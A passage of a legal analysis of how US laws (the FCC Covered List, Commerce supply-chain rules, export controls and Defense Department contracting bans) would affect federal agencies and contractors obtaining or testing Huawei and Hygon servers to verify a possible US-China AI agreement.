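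The FCC does not seem to have adopted the ban. Steptoe's *FCC Moves Full Speed Ahead On Covered List* (2026), dated 25 November, names the foreign-made classes on the list, and transceivers are not among them. The component rule already applies to Huawei's transceivers. It doesn't apply to those from Innolight, the largest maker in the world, because Innolight is not on the list. (The Commerce Department had considered its own rule on Chinese equipment in data centres, but shelved it.)

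A transceiver ban would have little effect on tests of a single server. It could matter if engineers wanted to connect several Ascend machines with the same transceivers that Chinese data centres use, although the exemption for government use should cover those too.

### The Covered List and the four arrangements

The Covered List does not stop an agency from buying a Huawei server. An agency with a Section 889 waiver should be able to import one for the government's exclusive use if no other ban applies. Importing the server directly would be safer than ordering it from an American dealer, because the FCC has proposed to ban the marketing of unauthorized covered equipment and is still asking whether to exempt sales to the government. An agency could also look for an older Huawei server that is already in the United States with a valid authorization.

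A Hygon server is not covered equipment, but it would still need an FCC authorization or have to meet one of the import conditions. The condition for government use should again be enough. If the server contained Huawei chips, the component rule might prevent its maker from selling it on the open market, but the rule shouldn't affect a machine imported only for the agency.

**Loan or gift to an agency.** The import conditions depend on what the device is for, not on whether the agency pays for the server or China still owns it. The FCC's rules also don't depend on the meaning of "obtain", which is a major difficulty under Section 889 and Section 5949.

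**Reading reports from hardware that stays in China.** No device enters the United States, so the FCC has nothing to authorize. A vendor's root certificate is data, not a hardware component. The agency reading the reports might have a problem later if it used Huawei's software to check the signatures, because the FCC is asking whether to refuse to authorize devices that contain software from listed companies, and whether to ban people from downloading such software onto communications equipment. Section 302(c) should protect the agency's own computers, but perhaps not a contractor's.

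The FCC's rules would matter much more if an agreement also required Chinese hardware in American data centres, for example a signing device that Beijing trusts. If the device counted as communications equipment and contained a Huawei chip, it would need an authorization that the FCC could not grant. A private data centre can't claim the exemption for government use, but a government agency might be able to if it owned and operated the device itself. A device with a Hygon chip would not face this ban under the current rules.

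**Work by a contractor.** The FCC's rules have no equivalent of Part B, so a laboratory contractor would not lose federal contracts under them for using a Huawei server. But importing the server is harder for a contractor than for an agency. The government-use condition arguably applies if the government owns the machine and the contractor only operates it. A contractor or university that buys a server for its own research would probably have to rely on the testing condition. The current wording doesn't fit that research well, because trying to forge attestation reports doesn't check compliance with FCC rules, develop a product or judge whether one is suitable for sale. The proposed wording, "testing and evaluation", would fit much better, and 40 machines should be plenty. Until the FCC decides, the agency could import the server, retain ownership and place it at the laboratory for government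 work only.

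## Commerce Department rules on technology supply chains

The Commerce Department can block almost any transaction in Chinese computer technology, including the purchase of a single Hygon server, but only after a formal decision. It does not appear to have made one that covers Huawei or Hygon servers. Its power over information and communications technology and services (ICTS) comes from an executive order, so the President could change the rules to accommodate an AI agreement without asking Congress to amend a ban.

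### What the order forbids

President Trump signed Executive Order 13873 in May 2019, declaring a national emergency over foreign adversaries' ability to exploit weaknesses in American computers and networks. The order relies on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the statute behind most US sanctions. The emergency lapses unless the President renews it each year. The Federal Register (2019) lists a notice of 11 May 2026, presumably the latest renewal.

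The order prohibits "any acquisition, importation, transfer, installation, dealing in, or use" of ICTS in which a foreign country or its nationals have an interest. But this applies only once the Secretary of Commerce, after consulting other departments, has made two findings. One is that a person under a foreign adversary's ownership, control, jurisdiction or direction designed, developed, made or supplied the technology. The other is that the transaction poses at least one of three risks:

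- an undue risk of sabotage or subversion of ICTS in the United States
- an undue risk of catastrophic effects on critical infrastructure or the digital economy
- any other unacceptable risk to national security or to the safety of Americans.

Commerce issued interim rules for these decisions in January 2021 and final rules in December 2024. The final rules took effect in February 2025 and are in Part 791 of Title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations. They set the process for imposing restrictions but add none themselves, as the law firm Troutman's *Inside New Commerce Tech Restrictions* (2025) points out.

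### What Commerce can review

Part 791, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, a reference site for importers, defines ICTS as any hardware, software, product or service "primarily intended" to process, store, retrieve or communicate information electronically. A Kunpeng server, an Ascend card and a Hygon processor all qualify, whether or not they are telecommunications equipment. The technology must also fall within one of several broad categories, and the category for critical and emerging technologies includes artificial intelligence, advanced computing and semiconductors.

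Part 791 names China as a foreign adversary and covers any company headquartered there, so Huawei and Hygon both have the required link to a foreign adversary. The rule also treats technology as Chinese-supplied if a Chinese company updates or services it. An American-made server that received firmware updates from Hygon might count as Chinese-supplied.

"Dealing in" ICTS means buying, selling, reselling, receiving, licensing or acquiring it, or doing other business that conveys it. Some companies asked Commerce to limit the term to financial transactions. Commerce refused because technology can also enter the country through a technology transfer or a free service (*Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain*, Federal Register). A loan or gift of a Chinese server is therefore a transaction under Part 791, whether or not "obtain" in Section 889 covers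 it.

The rules do not define "use." Commerce declined to exclude research and testing from the term, and also rejected an exemption for legitimate cybersecurity research. It feared that a company could use some honest research as cover for its other activities. Its example was a company based in a foreign adversary country. An American laboratory taking apart a Chinese chip is in a different position, but it gets no exemption either.

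### From a review to a final determination

Commerce may open a review on its own initiative or after another agency refers a transaction to it. The review then goes through these steps:

1. The Secretary assesses whether the transaction is within scope, has the link to a foreign adversary and poses one of the three risks.
2. The heads of other departments have 21 days to comment. They include the Secretaries of State and Defense and the Director of National Intelligence.
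3. If the Secretary still sees a problem, the Secretary signs an initial determination that proposes a ban or mitigation (conditions that reduce the risk) and gives the supporting facts. The other departments get another 21 days' notice before Commerce serves it on the parties.
4. The parties have 30 days to respond, which the Secretary may extend by up to 30 more. They can dispute the facts or offer mitigation.
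5. The Secretary seeks the other departments' agreement. A department that says nothing for 14 days is presumed to agree, and any objection must come from a deputy secretary or someone of similar or higher rank.
6. The Secretary issues a final determination that prohibits the transaction, allows it or allows it with mitigation. The deadline is 180 days after Commerce served the initial determination, but the Secretary can extend it.

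The risk factors include the technology's capabilities, the adversary's control over the supplier, where the parties operate, how severe and likely the harm is, and whether mitigation could reduce it. An isolated test server should pose little risk on most of these factors but a high risk on control, since a Chinese supplier's obligations to Beijing are the reason for the review.

The State Department could object if Commerce tried to ban hardware that an AI agreement depended on. Part 791 has no procedure for resolving such an objection, so the dispute might well go to the White House.

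As of December 2024, Commerce had reviewed only everything a given company supplied, not individual purchases, so it is unlikely to single out one laboratory's server. The greater danger to verification work is a general ban on Hygon's products with no exception for that work.

The maximum civil penalty for breaking a ban is $250,000 per violation, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. A wilful violation can bring a $1 million fine and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison.

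### Whether the rules bind a federal agency

The rules probably bind private parties but not federal agencies. Part 791 bars any "person" from being a party to a prohibited transaction, and it defines a person as an individual or an entity. Entities include partnerships, corporations and any "other non-U.S. governmental organization". That phrase could mean a foreign government body or any organization outside the US government, but neither reading naturally includes a US agency. The second reading fits better because "other" suggests that the phrase also describes the corporations listed before it, which aren't foreign government bodies.

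The order's own definition is broader and ends with "or other organization", which could include an agency, but courts would probably read it to exclude the federal government. They presume that "person" in a statute excludes the government, as the Supreme Court did in Return Mail v. Postal Service in 2019. The order also says it does not impair the authority other laws give to agencies.

It could be argued that the rules do cover federal agencies, because neither the order nor Part 791 expressly exempts official government business, although many sanctions rules under IEEPA do. Part 791 also lets Commerce review transactions that involve property under US jurisdiction, such as a server in Tennessee, no matter who conducts them. Commerce could perhaps review an agency's purchase on that basis, but the prohibition would still not bind the agency, because the agency is not a "person" under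 the rules.

In practice, an agency's freedom would be limited because its suppliers are persons covered by the rules. Designers, sellers, brokers and other intermediaries all count as parties to a transaction. If Commerce banned sales of Hygon servers, an American dealer could not sell one to the Energy Department, even if the department could lawfully own it. Under the order, all agencies must also help carry it out, so an agency that bought banned equipment would need support from the White House. The Department of Homeland Security barred civilian agencies from using DeepSeek's AI products in 2026, according to Boston 25 News' *China defends DeepSeek after US ban of its AI from government systems*.

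Part 791 has two exclusions. One covers transactions that the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States is reviewing or has reviewed, which is unlikely to help someone buying a server. The other covers purchases by a US person that are "authorized under a U.S. government-industrial security program", presumably the programme under which contractors handle classified information. This exclusion might help a national laboratory, but the programme mainly clears companies and buildings, and it isn't obvious when buying a computer would count as authorized under it. A laboratory that wants to rely on this exclusion should ask its agency to authorize the specific purchase in a classified contract.

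### A contractor or importer who acts for an agency

If an American dealer imported a Hygon server for a national laboratory, Part 791 would apply to the dealer as importer and seller, and to the company that runs the laboratory as end user. The import would be lawful under these rules today because no determination covers it.

Buying equipment before a ban gives less protection under the Commerce rules than under Section 5949. Commerce can review any transaction initiated, pending or completed since 19 January 2021, even if the contract was signed or a government permit was granted before then. A software update counts as a new transaction, and bringing software into the country electronically counts as importing it. If the laboratory bought a server in 2027 and Commerce banned Hygon's products in 2028, its engineers might be unable to download new firmware, even if Commerce let them keep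 the server.

The rules could also cover a contractor who reads reports from a server in China. Troutman warns that the rules can apply to Americans who use foreign adversary software anywhere in the world. Sending a random number to a Kunpeng server and getting a signed report back arguably counts as using that server, and the definition of an ICTS transaction mentions data transmission.

The contractor might reply that a signed file, which it can check on an isolated computer, poses too little risk to justify a ban. A weaker argument is that IEEPA doesn't let the President regulate personal communications or informational materials. TikTok won a preliminary injunction partly on this ground after the 2020 action against it, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Updates ICTS Regulations With New App Controls* (2023). But TikTok carries people's own messages and videos, which are not much like a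 report that one machine signs for another.

### Kaspersky and connected vehicles

Commerce has used the power against one company and one class of products. In June 2024 it prohibited Kaspersky from selling antivirus and cybersecurity software to people in the United States, and gave the company until 29 September to stop updating existing copies. Customers who kept using those copies faced no penalties. The ban did not cover Kaspersky's threat intelligence, its training, or its purely informational or educational consulting services.

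That exception is mildly encouraging for anyone who only wants to read attestation reports, since Commerce distinguished information about threats from software that runs on American machines. But Commerce also concluded that Kaspersky's proposed mitigations, which included having a trusted third party verify the security of its products, were not enough. Its main concern was that the Russian government could direct the company, which an outside check of the code doesn't prevent. Commerce could raise the same concern about the Chinese government and Hygon.

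The connected-vehicle rule of January 2025 restricts Chinese and Russian technology that lets cars communicate or drive themselves. Its software bans start with model year 2027 and its hardware bans with model year 2030. The rule imposes duties on importers and manufacturers, not drivers. Huawei supplies car electronics, so the rule affects some of its products, but not its servers.

The vehicle rule is a better model for verification than the Kaspersky decision because it includes a system of authorizations. Commerce can issue a general authorization for a type of transaction, and companies that meet the conditions can use it without applying. For anything else, a company can apply for a specific authorization, which Commerce considers case by case. When Commerce proposed the rule in September 2024, its candidates for general authorization included vehicles used only for display, testing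 or research and kept off public roads.

### The shelved rule on data-centre equipment

Commerce had also been working on restricting sales of Chinese equipment for American data centres. Reuters reported that the Trump administration had shelved the restrictions, in an article The Standard carried as *US China trade detente fuels mothballing of key China tech curbs*. Semafor covered the report on 12 February 2026 in *Trump administration holds off on China tech curbs*. The administration also put on hold measures against TP-Link routers, Chinese electric trucks and buses, and Chinese telecoms companies' operations in the United States.

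Unnamed sources told Reuters that the decisions followed the trade truce of October 2025, after which leaders told staff in the office responsible for foreign technology threats to "focus on Iran and Russia". Commerce removed the head of that office in January. One source said that her successor, Katelyn Christ, might revive some of the measures if relations with China worsened. Commerce told Reuters that it was using its powers against foreign technology risks.

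Jeydel (2026), in *How FCC Covered List Blitz Is Sidelining Commerce Dept*, wrote on 21 August that the office had imposed no new restrictions since Trump's second term began, while the FCC had repeatedly added new classes of equipment to its Covered List. Commerce doesn't appear to have issued an ICTS rule since that article. The pause seems to depend on trade relations rather than any finding that the equipment is safe, so an agency planning several years of tests shouldn't assume it will last.

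If Commerce revived the shelved rule without exceptions, the rule might block a Chinese signing device that Beijing wanted in American data centres under an AI agreement. Private companies run most of those data centres, and Part 791 clearly binds them.

### What an authorization could look like

Nobody currently needs an ICTS authorization for verification equipment, and there is no standard form for requesting one. Part 791 allows otherwise prohibited transactions that are "authorized by the Secretary", and the order mentions licences. Many companies asked for a licensing process, but Commerce left it out of the final rule and said it was still considering the idea.

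If Commerce wrote a new rule on servers or data-centre equipment, the simplest solution would be to include a general authorization. It could cover a limited number of machines that the government owns or has asked a contractor to test, on condition that they stay off other networks and hold no real user data. It would need to cover firmware updates explicitly, since each one is a separate transaction. A Chinese signing device in a working American data centre would probably need a specific authorization, with conditions on what it could connect to and who could service it.

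If Commerce instead acted against Hygon as a company, it could put similar terms in a mitigation agreement, which Hygon might have to sign along with the importer and the laboratory. An exception written into the determination would be better, because the American testers would not depend on Hygon keeping its promises.

Neither kind of permission would lift Section 889 or other federal bans, which Part 791 leaves in force. The Secretary could amend or revoke either at any time. The President could provide a firmer exemption by amending the order to exclude equipment that an agreement requires, although a later President could reverse that. A statute would last longer, and the order already allows exceptions "to the extent provided by statutes".

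## Export controls on using Huawei chips and on sending technology to Huawei or Hygon

An agency could break US export law just by receiving a Chinese server or reading its reports. The export rules forbid people to buy or use goods they know were made or moved illegally, and the Commerce Department presumes that Huawei's main AI chips were. The rules also limit the items and information that Americans may give Huawei and Hygon, and joint work on verification would involve sharing a good deal of both.

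### General Prohibition 10

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs export controls. Its regulations apply to hardware, software and technology (information needed to develop, make or use a product) in the United States, to American items anywhere, and to some foreign-made items that depend on American tools or designs. An Ascend chip that has never left China may therefore fall under the regulations because of the equipment used to make it.

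The last of the ten general prohibitions in BIS's *Part 736* bars anyone from buying, storing, using, loaning, transporting or servicing an item subject to the regulations with knowledge that a violation "has occurred, is about to occur, or is intended to occur" in connection with it. BIS's enforcement rules include a matching offence, which also covers negotiations to facilitate those acts.

Knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, according to *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use* (Lichtenbaum, 2025). Lichtenbaum, a former assistant secretary of commerce for export administration, writes that BIS came to use this prohibition more aggressively. It once mattered mostly to companies that discovered their own illegal exports and had to leave the goods alone until BIS gave them a waiver. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, BIS published a list of aircraft that had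 apparently flown into Russia in breach of the rules, which made it hard for anyone who then serviced one of them to claim not to know.

### The presumption about Ascend chips

On 13 May 2025, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) warned in its *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* that using Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C or 910D AI chips without authorization could lead to fines, imprisonment or the loss of export privileges. The warning applies to people abroad as well as in the United States.

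BIS reasons that the designers of these chips probably used American software, or their factories used equipment derived from American technology, and either would bring the chips under the regulations. Sending the design files to the factory and sending the finished chips back to the designer each probably needed a licence. The involvement of certain companies on the Entity List, including Huawei, could create a further licence requirement. Unless BIS granted the licences, it sees a "high probability" that someone broke the rules.

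A buyer can rebut the presumption by confirming with the supplier that BIS authorized both transfers, but few sellers of Ascend chips could show this. The guidance isn't a regulation, so a court would still have to decide whether a particular chip fell under the rules and what the buyer knew. According to Freshfields' *BIS Guidance Targets PRC Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), however, the guidance effectively requires a licence for any use of these chips.

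BIS does not appear to have withdrawn the guidance as of late November 2026. On 19 November it formally ended most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing plan from January 2025. But according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS kept the worldwide reach of its rule on foreign-made advanced chips, one of the main legal supports for the presumption.

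### Newer Ascend chips, Kunpeng and Hygon

The presumption covers the three listed chips and any other chip from a China-headquartered company that meets the definition in export classification 3A090. That definition depends mainly on total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Under thresholds that BIS set in 2023, a data-centre chip qualifies if it scores at least 4,800, and one that scores 1,600 can qualify if its performance is high enough relative to its area.

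The Ascend 910B scores 5,120 at its reported speed of 320 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Huawei announced the Ascend 950 series in September 2025 with a speed of 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives a score of 8,000. An agency should therefore assume the presumption also covers the newer Ascend chips.

Kunpeng and Hygon server processors do far less arithmetic than AI accelerators, so they fall well below the thresholds. BIS has not named any Hygon product, though Hygon's more powerful DCU accelerators might meet the definition.

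General Prohibition 10 itself has no performance threshold. If SMIC made a recent Kunpeng processor for Huawei with American equipment, much of BIS's reasoning would apply to that processor too. But BIS has not put the public on notice about that processor, so the government would have to prove what the buyer knew. The case against a Hygon processor would be weaker still, because there is little evidence about who makes it.

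An original Ascend 910 from 2019 is probably the safest accelerator to buy, because TSMC could still lawfully make chips for Huawei then. A buyer could use dated records to rebut any suspicion that the chip was made unlawfully. Huawei's researchers in Zurich built their attestation prototype on that generation, so it would be useful for early tests, though less informative about the machines China runs now.

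### The allowance for technical analysis

In the guidance, BIS says it will not take enforcement action against anyone who obtains one of these chips only to determine an individual chip's technical capabilities, such as by destructive testing.

Opening an Ascend 910C to study its circuits fits this description. Trying to make the chip sign a false report probably fits too, since resistance to forgery is a technical capability, although BIS may have been thinking of speed and manufacturing quality. Testing several hundred linked accelerators fits poorly because the promise concerns an individual chip. Once an agency starts to rely on a chip's reports, it no longer has the chip solely for evaluation.

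The promise also leaves the prohibition in force, and BIS could withdraw the promise. A cautious laboratory may therefore not want to rely on it for a project that lasts years. No licence exception applies to General Prohibition 10. Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* notes that relief requires a separate waiver.

### Why Huawei and Hygon are on the Entity List

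BIS added Huawei and dozens of its affiliates to the Entity List on 16 May 2019. It cited a federal indictment that accused Huawei of breaking US sanctions on Iran and obstructing justice. BIS added Hygon on 24 June 2019 as part of a group of Chinese supercomputing organizations, citing military uses of computers made by Sugon, Hygon's largest shareholder.

BIS's *§ 744.11 License requirements that apply to entities* requires exporters to get a licence when a listed company is a party to the transaction, to the extent stated in that company's Entity List entry. For Huawei and Hygon, the requirement covers essentially everything subject to the regulations, including ordinary software that exporters could send to most other Chinese companies without a licence. BIS generally presumes that it will deny these applications. According to BIS's *Entity List* page, it will deny a licence if any applicable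 policy requires denial, even if another favours approval.

None of this stops an agency from buying from Huawei or Hygon.

### What a joint verification team would have to send

Suppose American engineers test a Hygon server, find a flaw in how it measures software, and want Hygon to fix it before the agreement relies on that model. Over the life of the project they might send Huawei or Hygon any of the following:

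| Item | Licence needed? | What publishing it first would change |
|---|---|---|
| A random number for a new report | Probably not, because it is neither software nor technology | Nothing |
| Test or measurement code | Yes, if it is unpublished | Usually removes the requirement |
| A description of a security flaw | Yes for Hygon; some disclosures to Huawei are exempt | Usually removes the requirement, but tells attackers about the flaw |
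| Advice on redesigning a chip or its firmware | Yes | Helps only if the advice is general enough to publish |
| An American monitoring device or test machine | Yes | Nothing, because publication frees information and software but not hardware |
| A borrowed Chinese server on its way home | Yes, because it falls under the regulations while it is in the United States | Nothing |

The regulations generally don't cover published information, apart from exceptions such as some encryption software. If the team put its measurement code in a public repository with no restrictions on access, Hygon could download it. Publishing the code would also suit verification, since China would want to inspect any program that measures its machines.

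Reporting security flaws is harder, because researchers normally tell the vendor privately and publish after it has had time to fix the product, while export law favours telling the vendor and the public at the same time. In August 2020 BIS added an exemption to Huawei's entry for information about vulnerabilities in Huawei's products, but only where the research is critical to keeping existing, fully operational networks and equipment reliable. Information about a flaw in a test server might not qualify, and Hygon's entry seems to have no similar exemption.

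The regulations do not cover technology and software that arise from fundamental research and that the researchers intend to publish, so a university team could probably warn Hygon before its paper appeared. A national laboratory that kept its results confidential could not rely on this exclusion.

The two sides might also write a common format for attestation reports through a standards body. The 2024 text of BIS's rules let Americans release certain technology and software to listed companies for standards work without a licence. BIS has since deleted the text of the paragraph that contained the details, so the team should check the exemption's current status.

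Sending items to an unlisted recipient in China could avoid the Entity List's restrictions. If the agency gave its software to an unlisted Chinese inspectorate, Huawei would not be a party to the transaction, and simple software might need no licence. But the agency couldn't use the inspectorate to pass the software on to Huawei's engineers. It would also need to check who owns the recipient. A BIS rule would extend the list's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed firms, but BIS has suspended it until 10 January 2027 (Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) gives the trade truce with China as the context).

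Some verification plans would have inspectors rerun part of a training job on trusted machines. Sending a Chinese company machines with advanced American accelerators would require a licence, even if the company were unlisted and outside China, according to BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). Giving the company remote access instead is now difficult at large scale. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes a new licence requirement for advanced chips bound for data centres that provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of total processing performance. That is roughly 760 Nvidia H100s, many more than rerunning a small sample would need.

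### Federal agencies and the exception for government use

Export controls probably bind federal agencies, unlike the Commerce Department's import-side rules. BIS's definition of a person expressly includes government agencies and departments. The regulations also contain a licence exception for agencies, which would be unnecessary if the rules didn't apply to them. BIS is unlikely to prosecute the Energy Department, but the department's lawyers would still want authorization.

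The exception, known as GOV, appears in eCFR's *§ 740.11 Governments, international organizations, international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention*. It lets an agency export items solely for its own official use, or to carry out a programme with a foreign government if the programme is "authorized by law and subject to control by the President by other means." An AI agreement in force would probably meet that test, but an informal project between two laboratories might not.

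Contractors who provide scientific or technical support can use the agency's authorization if they work in a facility that the government owns or operates, or under a government employee's direct supervision. Most Energy Department laboratories are on government property, so their staff should often qualify. The Energy and Defense Departments can also direct an export in writing. A private company working on its own premises could use a separate provision for agreements with foreign governments. It would need a contract with the agency and written authorization from the agency's head or a delegate, listing the items and recipients.

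Exporters may not use a licence exception for a listed company unless the company's entry allows it, and the entries for Huawei and Hygon do not appear to allow the GOV exception in general. For companies on its list of military end users, BIS does allow the exception for official use by US agencies, as CustomsMobile's copy of the regulations shows. BIS also allows the normal exceptions for items that fall under the regulations only because a foreign factory used American technology to make them for Huawei. Hygon is subject to a stricter rule without that allowance.

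GOV is therefore most useful when the recipient is an unlisted part of the Chinese government. Even then, some controls on who receives an item and for what purpose still apply. BIS separately forbids Americans to support Chinese military-intelligence users without a licence, which could be a problem if an agreement covered data centres that such users operate.

The simplest fix would be for BIS to amend the Huawei and Hygon entries so that agencies and their contractors could use License Exception GOV for verification. This would not require Congress to act. BIS could copy GOV's provisions for nuclear safeguards and chemical weapons inspections, but it would have to waive General Prohibition 10 separately.

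### Could reading a report count as use?

An Ascend chip in a Chinese data centre may be subject to General Prohibition 10, so the agency's legal position depends on what it does with the chip. The regulations define "use" for some purposes as operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing. But they put defined terms in quotation marks, and General Prohibition 10 does not put the word in quotation marks, so a court might give "use" its ordinary meaning.

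If the data centre's operator puts signed reports in a shared folder and the agency downloads them, the agency is not using the chip under either meaning of "use", because it handles only the reports.

Sending a random number is closer to using the chip, because the number makes the chip compute a signature for the agency. Someone who sends work to a cloud computer surely uses its processor. The agency could reply that it doesn't choose the work and only receives a statement about it. It could also avoid sending anything by having the operator take the random number from a public source that publishes a new one every few minutes. The number would still prove that the report was recent.

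Running American test programs on an Ascend machine in China would probably count as using the chip, and helping to maintain the machine would be legally riskier. Lichtenbaum reports that BIS officials have told industry groups they regard most activities connected with these chips as a problem, including updates to software that supports the chip, which they call servicing. He finds the legal basis for this view unclear, and BIS has apparently not put it in an official document. Even under this broad view, someone who only reads reports and never touches the chip has a good argument that they aren't violating the controls, but an agency building a permanent system should get BIS to confirm this in writing.

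No published presumption applies if a Hygon processor signs a report about its own virtual machine, but the presumption about Ascend chips becomes relevant if an Ascend accelerator signs the report or if the agency's request makes the accelerator do extra work.

### Buying, borrowing and contractors

An agency that buys an Ascend card for laboratory tests can cite BIS's promise, but it should still ask for a waiver that names the machines, the tests and the people who will do them. BIS has published no such presumption for Hygon servers, and buying one sends Hygon little beyond payment and an order form. But returning a faulty server for repair is an export, and so is sending Hygon an unpublished technical report on the fault.

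General Prohibition 10 covers storing and using, and the agency would do both with a borrowed Ascend server. The dispute over the word "obtain" in Section 889 is irrelevant here because General Prohibition 10 doesn't use that word. The agency would also need a licence to return a server to Huawei or Hygon, so the loan terms should let it destroy the server instead or make the return depend on a licence.

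Contractors risk the most, because BIS can fine them or take away their export privileges. A laboratory contractor should have written authorization for the Ascend work before it negotiates with Huawei, since negotiating to facilitate a forbidden use can itself be an offence. If its engineers explain unpublished test methods to a visiting Huawei engineer during joint tests in Tennessee, they release technology to Huawei, just as they would by emailing the methods to Shenzhen.

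## Defense Department bans and government-wide exclusion orders

The Defense Department faces bans on Chinese hardware that other departments don't. It is also the agency most likely to run inspections under an AI agreement, since one of its agencies has already run them under nuclear treaties. Since 30 June 2026, the department has generally been unable to sign a contract with Huawei for anything, including an accelerator card that Section 889 might allow. These bans don't apply to the Energy and State Departments, so it matters which department owns the test machines. Exclusion orders under a separate statute can bind any agency, but none of the public ones appears to name Huawei or Hygon.

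### Section 1656: nuclear deterrence and homeland defence

Section 1656 of the 2018 National Defense Authorization Act bans Huawei's telecommunications equipment from nuclear deterrence and homeland defence missions. *Class Deviation* (2026), an instruction to defence buyers from the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department), defines these missions. Nuclear deterrence includes commanding nuclear forces, warning of an attack and keeping the government running after one, while homeland defence includes ballistic missile defence. For these missions, contracting officers may not "procure or obtain" anything that needs the banned equipment to work.

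Checking compliance with a limit on AI training probably isn't part of the deterrence or homeland defence mission. Deterrence normally means being able to retaliate, and homeland defence means stopping an attack, whereas a verifier collects evidence about whether another country is keeping a promise. The missions must also belong to the Defense Department, so an Energy Department office could not be carrying them out.

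The answer could change with the terms of the agreement. If the agreement limited the use of AI in nuclear command systems, and the reports went to the officers who watch for signs of an attack, the verification computer would arguably support deterrence. Both definitions also use the word "including", which leaves room for activities they don't list. An official who thinks a rival's secret AI system could threaten American cities might therefore call verification homeland defence. The department could reduce this risk by keeping the verification computer separate from its warning systems.

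Hygon would be covered only if the Secretary of Defense designated it, as under Section 889, and then only for telecommunications equipment. The instruction has no exception for equipment that can't route traffic, so it could still prohibit a small signing board that qualifies for that exception under Section 889.

The Secretary of Defense may grant the one-year waiver only once, and must certify both that the department has safeguards that guarantee it can carry out the mission and that it is removing the equipment. A test server that engineers will destroy within the year might meet these conditions, but a permanent monitoring system would not.

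### Who is on the Section 1260H list

Section 1260H of the 2021 defence act requires the Defense Department to publish a list of "Chinese military companies" that operate directly or indirectly in the United States. At first, being listed mostly affected a company's reputation, but later acts added contracting bans. The department announced an update on 13 February 2026, withdrew it, and published a nearly identical list on 10 June, according to DLA Piper (2026).

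The Department of Defense's June list, *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026), names both Huawei Investment & Holding and its subsidiary Huawei Technologies. The stated grounds are that the holding company is directly affiliated with China's industry ministry and indirectly affiliated with the commission that oversees state-owned companies. The statute doesn't require a listed company to make weapons, and the notice doesn't claim that Huawei does.

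The list includes Sugon, Hygon's largest shareholder, and Inspur, another large Chinese server maker, but not Hygon itself. Section 805 of the 2024 defence act extends the contracting ban to "any entity subject to the control" of a listed company, as Wifcon's *Prohibition of the Department of Defense Procurement Related to Entities* shows. The ban would therefore also cover Hygon if Sugon controls it.

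It is uncertain whether Sugon controls Hygon. The Federal Register's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List and Revision of an Entry* (2019) described Sugon as the majority owner of Higon, the parent company in the Hygon group. Sugon's stake in Hygon has since fallen below 30%. The instruction uses the definition of control from the rules on foreign investment, under which a shareholder with a dominant minority of the votes can have control if those votes let it decide important matters. A lawyer would need to look at Hygon's other shareholders and its board before advising that Sugon does not control it.

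The instruction also goes further than the statute by defining a Chinese military company to include any Chinese company on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which includes Hygon. The ban itself applies only to such companies "operating in the United States", which Hygon may not be. But the standard form requires every seller to state that it is not a Chinese military company, without that qualification, and Hygon couldn't truthfully sign it. Because the department added this part of the definition itself, it could probably change it for verification work without asking Congress.

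### Section 805: direct and indirect purchases

Section 805 contains two bans. Since 30 June 2026, the Defense Department may not enter into, renew or extend a contract with a listed company or any company it controls. From 30 June 2027, the department also may not buy these companies' end products or services through third parties, according to JD Supra. The department has so far written contracting rules only for the first ban.

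The indirect ban has an important exception for components. Arnold & Porter (2023) explain that the statute uses an existing definition, under which a component is something supplied to the government as part of an end item or of another component. A processor inside a server is a component, but the same processor in a box by itself is an end item. The results are rather odd for anyone who wants to study Chinese chips:

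| Purchase by the Defense Department | Until 29 June 2027 | From 30 June 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| A server or accelerator card from Huawei itself | Ban applies | Ban applies |
| The same server or card from an American dealer | No ban | Ban applies |
| A server with a Kunpeng processor, built and sold by an unlisted company | No ban | Probably no ban, because the processor is a component |
| A Hygon-based server that Sugon or Inspur built, from an American dealer | No ban | Ban applies |
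| A Hygon processor by itself, from an American dealer | No ban | Ban applies if Sugon controls Hygon |

These answers apply only to Section 805. Section 889 would still forbid many of the Huawei purchases, and Section 5949 will add another ban in December 2027.

Section 805 also exempts services that connect to a third party's facilities and contracts the department signed before the relevant ban began. According to the instruction, the direct ban doesn't apply to authorized intelligence activities. If a defense intelligence agency bought a Huawei server to learn how its firmware could forge reports, the purchase might well qualify. Calling it an intelligence activity has a drawback, because a computer system used for intelligence is a critical system under Section 5949. The description would also fit poorly if the server were used for joint tests with Chinese engineers.

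The newer ban has no general exception for testing. The same instruction also carries out an older ban on buying military goods from Chinese military companies, which has express exceptions for testing and for gathering intelligence. The drafters of the newer ban included the intelligence exception but not the testing one, so it would be hard to argue that they meant to allow testing.

The Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment, the chief buyers of the military services and the acquisition executives of other defence components may waive the direct ban case by case. They can't delegate the decision. A waiver must explain why the department needs more time to comply and include a detailed plan for phasing out the Chinese products.

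The phase-out plan is a poor fit for an agreement that relies on Huawei hardware indefinitely, but the rule on duration is more helpful. A waiver may last until the official finds that commercial suppliers outside China can provide "quality goods and services in the quantity demanded". No supplier outside China can provide a processor whose reports Huawei's root key certifies, so on one reading the waiver would never have to end. An opponent would say that the phrase refers to servers in general, which many American companies sell. The first reading fits better when the purchase is meant to study the chip, since an American server would be useless for that.

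### The Alibaba instruction

In July 2026 the Defense Department told its contracting officers not to apply the definition of a Chinese military company to Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company. This suspended one consequence of Alibaba's listing but left the listing itself in place.

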